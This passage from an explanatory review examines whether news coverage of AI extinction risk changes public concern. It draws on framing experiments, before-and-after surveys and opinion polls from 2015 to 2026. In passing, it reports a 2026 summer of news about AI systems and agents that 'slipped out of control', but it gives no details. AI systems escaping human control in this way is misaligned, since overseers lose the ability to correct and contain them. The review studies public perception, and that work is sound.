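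Researchers could test most of this with the item's text. They could randomly assign people to read it under io9's headline, the "Terminator centre" headline or a plain one about a university studying technological risks. They could measure discounting by asking readers whether the writer meant the warning seriously, and check whether readers had pictured the wrong danger by asking them to explain why a machine might harm people. They would also need to ask how likely readers think such a disaster is, and repeat the question a week later. To study reputation, they would need to show the same versions to AI researchers and ask if those researchers would work on the problem under their own names.

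## Do serious warnings in the news raise concern, and do they crowd out other worries?

Serious warnings in the news make readers think AI is somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, at least for a few minutes. The largest experiment on the subject found no consistent sign that the warnings make readers care less about the harms AI does now. It is less clear whether the warnings cause lasting worry, and researchers have barely tested whether they lead anyone to act.

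### Five headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

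One group of participants read five headlines, each with the opening lines of its story, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about harms that AI causes now, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

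In the first study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability of causing a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In the third study, the difference was 0.25. Either difference is about what you would see if one reader in four moved up a point, say from 3 to 4, and the rest didn't change their ratings. The effect is modest, but participants read only five headlines.

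The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31. The number is bigger, but the difference is only about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If the headlines had no effect on anything, three or four of 69 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so each result has to meet a stricter one.

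The capability question is also a little muddled. Participants judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, but someone may think that AI could wipe out humanity and almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study, and in the later ones they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

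To find out whether the extinction headlines crowded out other worries, they looked at how the same readers rated the immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
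| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are increases, though only the first is statistically reliable. If anything, reading about extinction made people in that study more suspicious of AI in general. The one decrease, of 0.42 in the second study, would be expected if extinction warnings distracted people from other worries, and it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

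The third study was larger and did not find that fall again. A calculation from its uncorrected p-values roughly rules out a drop of more than 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point ratings, which is better evidence than simply failing to find an effect. The third study doesn't explain the result of the second, half of whose participants were British. The article's title also makes a slightly stronger claim than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

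Participants considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones, even after reading about extinction. But they gave the two kinds of harm roughly equal scores for impact, which is odd if they took the question literally, since a catastrophe for all of humanity would be worse than biased software. They may simply have given a high number to anything that sounded bad, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small changes in these scores.

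The experiment also differed from ordinary news reading. ChatGPT's rewriting removed differences between a tabloid and a broadsheet that might matter a great deal. The participants belonged to an online panel that pays people to answer surveys, and they gave their ratings straight after reading.

### What *Nature* feared

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction from AI draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Its best-known statement is *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. Price quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", whereas serious discussion of actual risks is. The editors compared such talk of doom to a magician's sleight of hand. They also thought that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating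 them.

Price holds that very large harms deserve attention even at low probabilities, and argues that wrongly dismissing a threat to everyone alive would be far worse than wrongly looking into one. People who want to set the subject aside therefore need a much stronger case than people who want to keep discussing it. Price supports this with two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A hospital emergency room investigates many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is worse than running an unnecessary test. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

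One could object that this rule would let anybody demand attention by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts the objection in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, where the probabilities people propose are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was 5%. A sceptic can reply that these answers are still guesses. The disagreement is then about how much weight expert guesses deserve, which is more useful to argue about than motives.

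Hoes and Gilardi's study helps settle only the part of the dispute about whether people can worry about two things at once. Its participants could, as Price had argued people can. Someone can read that AI might end humanity and still think that biased hiring software is a serious problem.

But survey participants can rate both dangers 8 out of 10 without having to choose between them. A minister with one free afternoon for AI has to choose between a meeting about deepfakes and a meeting about extinction, and editors with one front page and charities with one budget face similar choices. Price concedes that time and money are limited, and recommends that the same community work on both problems. Hoes and Gilardi did have people rank the risks in their first two studies, which forces a choice of sorts, but they tested for distraction using the ratings.

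So the experiment is evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make readers indifferent to present harms. It doesn't show whether the one-sentence warning of May 2023 prevented a law on facial recognition, or whether the warnings are true. A little distraction would be worth accepting if AI really might kill everyone and the stories got people to take the danger seriously. If it can't, the stories would be misleading even if they distracted nobody.

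### Alarming articles with little effect

Other researchers have had more trouble changing readers' minds. For *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) first counted the frames in 64 American news stories about AI. The two most common were "social progress", in which AI improves people's lives, and "Pandora's box", in which a technology escapes its makers' control. Obozintsev then edited a New York Times article into four versions, using the first frame, the second, both or neither, and gave them to 176 students.

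Neither frame changed how worried or afraid the students felt, how safe they thought AI was, or how much they worried that machines might threaten humanity's existence. The only statistically significant result was that students who read both frames together felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the good news more believable. That may be so, but the thesis reports three tests on each of twelve outcomes, and chance alone would produce about one or two significant results in 36 tests.

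The "Pandora's box" version was not very frightening, either. The article was about software that recognises emotions, and it warned only that an insurer might charge you more for looking depressed and that your boss might notice you were bored. Nobody should expect a story about these dangers to make students fear extinction. The study was also small enough to miss an effect like the one Hoes and Gilardi found, and Obozintsev could not check whether students had read the article.

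The students' comments may be more informative than their ratings. When asked what came to mind when they heard about AI, many wrote things like "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies", whichever version they had read. If people already associate AI with an apocalypse, one more gloomy article is unlikely to make them much more worried.

A German experiment found a similar gap between noticing an alarming article and believing it. For *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave about 1,150 people of working age one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that share a workspace with factory staff. Jobs, safety and workers' autonomy each had a positive and a negative article. In the safety articles, the robots were predicted to either reduce or increase severe injuries by 30%.

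Readers certainly noticed. They found the gloomy articles far more frightening and cold-hearted than the cheerful ones. Yet when they went on to rate such robots in general, the two groups were only a few points apart on a scale of 0 to 100. Perceived benefits averaged 62.8 after a gloomy article and 64.8 after a cheerful one. Perceived safety showed the largest gap, at 55.8 against 61.4. (The text of the article labels these last two figures as risk, which would mean that good news made people more afraid, but the averages for the individual questions show that they are safety scores.)

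The mislabelling casts doubt on a more ambitious claim by Brauner and colleagues, that bad news makes risk a "dealbreaker", so that people who see a robot as dangerous stop giving it much credit for being useful. That would be a kind of crowding out. But with the scale corrected, benefits seem to have counted for more among people who thought the robots less safe. The small differences in average opinion are a more reliable finding.

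The risk that a factory robot might injure someone is very different from the risk of a superintelligence. The invented articles also gave readers opposite facts, telling one group that injuries would fall and the other that they would rise. Readers given different facts should form different opinions, so the gap between the groups is not purely a framing effect.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to isolating one. They gave 718 Americans several pages of ordinary explanatory articles about AI, edited either to make the systems sound human or to avoid doing so. Some people read, for instance, that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made almost no difference to what readers thought about AI afterwards.

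Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms, in what Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday condition. Their views of AI's effect on society became more negative, and the statistical evidence for that shift was overwhelming. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe. They were no more or less likely to think that AI would replace human workers, which is another small piece of evidence that warnings about catastrophe don't crowd out other worries.

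The result was inconclusive for the belief that people might lose control of AI, even though that is what such articles are most directly about. The survey's design may explain this. Hou and colleagues asked about loss of control with one set of questions before the reading and a different set after it, always in the same order, so a change in the answers could partly reflect the change in questions. The same problem affects the result on safety testing.

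Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style. Their results fit that, as do those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose headlines covered different subjects in a similar style. But these results don't show that the same is true of jokes, because turning a warning into a joke changes a text much more than replacing "think" with "mechanisms" does.

### Asking before and after

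Some researchers have tested the effect of real news items by asking people the same questions before and after they read or watched one. The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, did this twice.

Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes the first round, held in December 2022. The group showed each of ten articles and videos to 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The items included a short Vox explainer, a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warning and a video by the YouTube star PewDiePie. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

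In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and this time it also asked how concerned they were, on a scale from 0 to 10. Concern rose after every item, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. Reading the whole TIME essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that everyone on Earth would die raised people's estimates of the risk of extinction the most, by 11 percentage points. A line from that essay had drawn laughter in the White House briefing room only weeks before.

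These effects look larger than those in the experiments, partly because the items were longer and partly because there was no control group. People who give a number, watch a video about the end of the world, and then give the number again can guess which way it is supposed to move. Even without that pressure, thinking about an unfamiliar question for ten minutes may change their answer.

Commenters on Otto's summary raised other problems. One pointed out that people on the survey platform are unusually liberal and educated. Two others disagreed about why the CNN segment had done so well. The first credited Hawking's reputation. The second replied that most of the segment was an interview with someone else, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. One item from each news source is too little to learn much about the sources themselves. The Observatory believes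 that trusted outlets such as The Economist are more persuasive than Fox News, which may be right, but its Economist and Fox items also differed in almost every other way.

Probability estimates are hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a casual survey of how Americans responded to arguments for AI risk. The results were so confusing that the researchers ran the survey four times.

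In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, surveyed an audience before and after a public event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. They reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for another 35, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys.

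The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something equally permanent rose from 50% to 70%. But people could choose among only seven ranges, so the median had to move by a whole range or not at all. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. People were also told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which makes a disaster easier to imagine.

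Nearly everything about the event made high numbers more likely. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, and the speaker helped write up the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limitations.

Estimates changed most among people who were new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. The groups are tiny, but it makes sense that an argument has most effect on people who haven't heard it. If that holds for news as well, the first serious article somebody reads about AI risk may matter more than dozens of later ones, and experiments should find smaller effects as the subject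 becomes more familiar.

### Believing, worrying and acting

Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of extinction from 13% to 20% may not worry about it, and many people who worry about something never write to a politician about it.

Most of these studies measured beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi mainly asked what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter, and a person could answer all of these questions without feeling worried. The Observatory's second round asked about both belief and worry, which did not always change together. A Fox News video about the White House's response to AI warnings raised estimates of extinction by about 8 points, the same as an item from The Economist, but raised concern by only half as much. With 50 viewers each, the difference could be noise, or watching officials discuss a danger may make it seem both real and under control.

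Action is the hardest of the three to study. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their measures, although their article focuses on beliefs. The Observatory asked people how likely they were to vote for a pause in AI development, but a survey answer doesn't commit anyone to voting that way.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction will never get enough people to act. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and other causes. They do not doubt the danger and want laws that would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but they think talking to the public about extinction is a poor way to get those laws.

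Their explanation draws on three findings from psychology: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives. Nobody has experienced a machine takeover, but parents can imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot. Several news stories about young people who killed themselves after doing so had also recently drawn enormous attention.

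The main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. People saw four messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

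This method is good at ranking messages and stops people from giving them all top marks, but it produces only a ranking. The order could be the same whether every message would get people to sign a petition or none would. The study had no control group and didn't ask anyone to sign a petition. Participants predicted what would move them, which people are not always good at.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single bad message can distort the result for a whole theme. This happened with mental health, where one clumsy line about an AI therapist lowered the theme's overall result. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme across all demographics, but they later report that it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That is still not a strong result, but a protest movement would want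 the support of young adults.

The psychological explanations are less certain than the ranking. If people reject messages about extinction because they can't bear to think about death, it is strange that stories about suicide are so effective. The need for a personal connection explains both results better. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred these mechanisms from other topics and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

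They also have to explain why people marched against nuclear weapons, which threaten everyone with death. In a footnote, they reply that the public had seen photographs of Hiroshima and that many people remembered the bombing of their own cities. That is a good answer. But if the threat of extinction from AI fails to move people because nothing like it has happened, a serious incident could change that, and a rule based on surveys from 2025 might not last.

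There is some sign that public concern is already growing. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk, and noted that few people searched Google for "AI extinction". But Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports on repeated surveys asking Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025, and 34% in 2026, after a summer of news about AI systems that had slipped out of control.

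The Observatory warns that its method is rough and that some people don't answer seriously, so the 34% means little by itself, though the rise is harder to dismiss. But people can put AI on a list without joining a movement, so the claim that warnings about extinction haven't produced a movement is compatible with steadily growing awareness.

The recommended themes have problems too. Jobs ranked first in the message test, but people in focus groups rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. The ranking doesn't reflect this weakness, which is serious for a message meant to get people to contact their representatives.

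Trippenbach and colleagues hope that attention to everyday harms will eventually help reduce the risk of extinction. This is close to the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, since *Nature*'s editors feared that talk of extinction would take attention away from everyday harms. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies, and those rules would also apply to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

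It might work, but they concede that it could stall at something like an age limit for chatbots, which would satisfy the parents and do nothing about a superintelligence. The approach also lacks the openness of a plain warning. A person who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots has agreed only to that, and a campaigner who later presents the signature as support for controls on superintelligence would have to justify doing so.

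## Has public concern followed the coverage?

Americans worried more about extinction from AI in late 2026 than in 2015, but their worry did not rise steadily with the coverage. News outlets began covering the risk of extinction routinely in the spring of 2023. Over the next three years, worry as measured by the question pollsters repeated most often fell, then returned to about where it had started. The polls can't show that news stories caused any of these changes, because people were also trying chatbots, fearing for their jobs and hearing warnings from scientists.

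### From 2015 to 2026

In April 2015, Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 44% were very or somewhat worried. When it repeated the question in January 2023, the share was 55% (Monmouth University, 2023). The second poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise. That poll took place two months after ChatGPT's release but before the pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME essay and the one-sentence statement on extinction, so those three could not have contributed to the increase.

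The polling firm YouGov (2023) began asking a similar question on 3 April 2023, days after the letter and the essay. It asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The newest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". All three pollsters offered two worried answers and two unworried ones.

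| Date | Pollster | Americans asked | Very or somewhat worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth University | 1,005 | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | 805 | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | YouGov | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 | 45% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 | 73% |

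The polls in the last column are not directly comparable, because Monmouth and Quinnipiac telephone people at random, while YouGov questions people who have signed up to take surveys online. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes opt-in online polls because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. If similar people sign up each year, this problem casts more doubt on the level of YouGov's figures than on whether they are rising or falling.

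YouGov also lets people answer "not sure", and 18% did so in the spring of 2026. Of the rest, 54% were concerned, still about 20 points below Quinnipiac's figure six months later. Some of that gap may reflect a real increase in concern. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI as a likely cause of extinction also jumped in 2026, after the summer's incidents. But Quinnipiac's question is easier to say yes to, since "could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than "will cause the end". If YouGov asked its question again now, we would have a better idea of how much opinion has changed.

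Surveys that ask broader questions about AI show different trends. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, by contrast, attitudes to AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults thought it did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before (Gallup, 2026).

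General pessimism about AI is also much older than the recent news. In a 1987 poll by another firm, 39% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. When Monmouth repeated the question, the figure was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023.

### How the question changes the answer

Measured public concern ranges from 73% to 6%, depending on what pollsters ask and how they ask it. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac, whose respondents had just heard an interviewer describe the danger. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

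Someone can be frightened of AI and still name the cost of living and healthcare when a pollster allows only two answers, especially if neither party gives them a way to vote on AI. "Don't care" is therefore a harsh way to describe the other voters. The poll does show that most people who say extinction is likely do not treat it as a political priority, which would matter a lot to a campaigner.

Relatively few Britons also name AI when surveys ask about the likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) asked them to choose up to three causes from a list, and 17% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. When Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group, asked British adults to name three causes without showing them a list, about 9% mentioned AI.

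The word "concerned" is ambiguous, because it can describe either how likely someone thinks a disaster is or how bad it would be. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it, and this may be common. In earlier American research by Rethink Priorities, the most frequent estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 1%, although the median was about 15%.

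Some of the concern may not be about AI in particular. In another survey, YouGov asked Americans about the possibility that "a technology", left unspecified, would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. Perhaps they were thinking of AI anyway, or of nuclear weapons. It may also be that about two in five people will say they are concerned whenever they are asked about human extinction.

When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves, the danger that the Singularity Institute's argument was about. So the 73% in the poll do not all fear a machine that escapes control.

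AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But people can want a slower pace because of jobs, schools or electricity bills.

Responses to general questions also depend on whether the survey offers a middle answer. Roser compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, though the margin varied with the answers offered. In Pew's survey, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were mainly excited. Quinnipiac offered no middle option when it asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said good. A headline figure from one poll is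 therefore hard to interpret without knowing the question and the answers offered.

### Several causes at once

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times about an AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota. His main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks that run day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator* (1984), "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. If a pollster asked Theusch whether AI was a threat, his answer might reflect his job, the film and that week's news, and he might not be able to say how much each one counted.

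Fear for jobs has grown. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, and the increase was larger among people under 30. That could explain much of the general gloom among young adults, but it explains worry about extinction less well. In Monmouth's polls, the share of people worried about extinction rose by 11 points between 2015 and 2023, while the share who thought AI would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. YouGov (2025) found that the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Concern about extinction rose over roughly the same months.

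It is less clear how daily use of AI affects concern. People who use AI at least weekly tend to like it, and 51% of them told YouGov in June 2025 that it would be good for society. In a March survey (YouGov, 2026), 62% of people who had seen AI used but never tried it expected mostly or entirely negative effects. If trying AI makes people like it more, its spread should have lowered concern. However, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful. Both can be true, because the fearful people in those countries may not be the ones using AI. Seeing what a chatbot can do may also alarm people who don't use one.

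Party loyalty may affect who worries about AI without much changing how many people do. An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by Business Insider, found that 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity. The share was 70% among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and 60% among those who had voted for Joe Biden. In September 2026 the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults a different question for Politico, and 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

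Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, stressed how closely the two sides agreed, but its figures add up to 72% on the left and 61% on the right, so the gap between the parties had reversed. Trump had opposed slowing AI down by then, and some of his supporters may have followed him. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the two polls used different questions. Still, opinion in the two parties can shift a long way in opposite directions while the national total barely changes.

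Incidents and expert warnings, such as Hinton's, are even harder to separate from coverage, because nearly everyone learns about them from the news. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a warning or the report of it worried people. We can ask a narrower question about framing, such as whether the public would have worried less if journalists had reported the same warning as a joke, but we can't answer it with polls that only record how worried people are.

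### Why two rising lines prove little

Worry about AI and the number of articles about it have both risen since 2021, but so have the number of people using chatbots, spending on data centres and the share of workers expecting job losses. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI also grew, from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. Any of these would correlate with concern. Eight polls about extinction, with three different wordings, provide far too little information to choose between at least five possible causes.

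Readers' concern could also influence editors, a possibility that McCombs and Shaw could not rule out in their study of the 1968 campaign. An editor who sees that 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival has a good commercial reason to commission another article about it.

YouGov's figure for fear of extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and December 2024, despite the surge in AI coverage that followed ChatGPT's launch. We would expect it to have risen if the amount of AI news drove that fear. The April 2023 reading may have been unusually high because the pause letter had just been in the news, in which case coverage did matter but its effect faded. Checking this properly would require a monthly count of extinction stories to compare with the polls, and the largest content analyses stop in October 2024.

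### People who follow the news

A better approach is to compare people who see different amounts of news. Monmouth did this in 2023 and found that people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried about extinction as those who had heard little or nothing. But age may be hiding an effect of news. Young adults had heard the most about AI and were the least worried, with 46% concerned compared with 61% of people aged 55 and over. Even if news made people of every age more worried, the overall comparison could miss it because the people who had heard a lot were more likely to be young.

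Other surveys give mixed results on whether better-informed people worry more about AI. MarketingProfs reports that in YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews several similar studies. In one by Lee and colleagues, people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. But in a Taiwanese study by Wen and Chen, people who followed science news tended to view AI more favourably.

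These results don't necessarily conflict. Science pages are full of discoveries, so someone who reads them will get a different picture of AI from someone who follows politics. The surveys of science fiction viewers had equally mixed results.

All of this research has the same flaw. People choose what to read, so someone who is already worried may click on every story about rogue AI, and then the worry causes the reading. To get around this, researchers could recruit several thousand people, record with their permission which articles they open, and ask them the same questions every month. They could then check whether each person becomes more worried after reading about extinction than in months without such stories. No published study appears to have done this for AI risk. This design would still miss headlines people glance at on someone else's phone, and it couldn't fully separate the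 effect of an article from that of the event it reports.

### Sudden bursts of news

Unexpected news gives researchers another chance to test whether coverage affects concern, since readers did not choose its timing. In January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov happened to ask Britons about the most likely causes of human extinction, and 43% chose nuclear war. After the invasion 61% did, while the figures for the other causes stayed about the same. People can evidently change their answers about a risk in the news within weeks, without changing their answers about other risks.

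AI later made a similar jump on the same list. It rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, then to 17% in 2023, around the time of the one-sentence statement. No other cause rose over those last 15 months. The timing fits an effect of the warnings, but it fits an effect of ChatGPT equally well, since the chatbot appeared between the last two surveys. The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed at about one in ten. They may have moved AI up their list of dangers without becoming more afraid of extinction, which would be closer to agenda-setting than to alarm.

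Public First interviewed people from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone. Starting a week earlier would have provided a cleaner test, because the pollster could have compared people interviewed before the warnings with people interviewed afterwards. Quinnipiac did ask about AI's effect on daily life both before and after the warnings, though six months apart. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and at the end of September 53% did. That answer barely changed over a summer of frightening news about AI agents, although the news might have changed what people thought about human survival.

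### Nervous countries

If alarming coverage makes people worry, people in countries with more of it should worry more. At first sight, they do. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds Americans unusually pessimistic, with 35% calling AI's present effect on society negative and 10% calling it positive. In Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were generally more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. This roughly matches Piper and Pearman's finding that AI coverage was more negative in North America than in China, India and the Middle East.

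But the regions also differ in income, age, kinds of work and trust in government, any of which could affect both the newspapers and their readers. North American journalists were gloomier about other subjects too, so the press and the public there may both simply be gloomier in general.

The gap between countries also predates the 2023 stories about extinction, so those stories can't have created it. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Worry was more common in rich countries such as Australia, France and the United States, while people in Brazil, India and Nigeria were more enthusiastic. The online panels in those last three countries leaned towards city dwellers, who may have been more hopeful than the rest of the population.

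How well public concern matches coverage also depends on which kind of alarming coverage we count. Middle Eastern coverage looks calm in tone, but the Middle East and Europe rank highest for mentions of existential risk in Allaham and colleagues' figures. In Brazil, Folha de S.Paulo has published comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons, yet Latin Americans are among the more excited about AI in the Ipsos survey.
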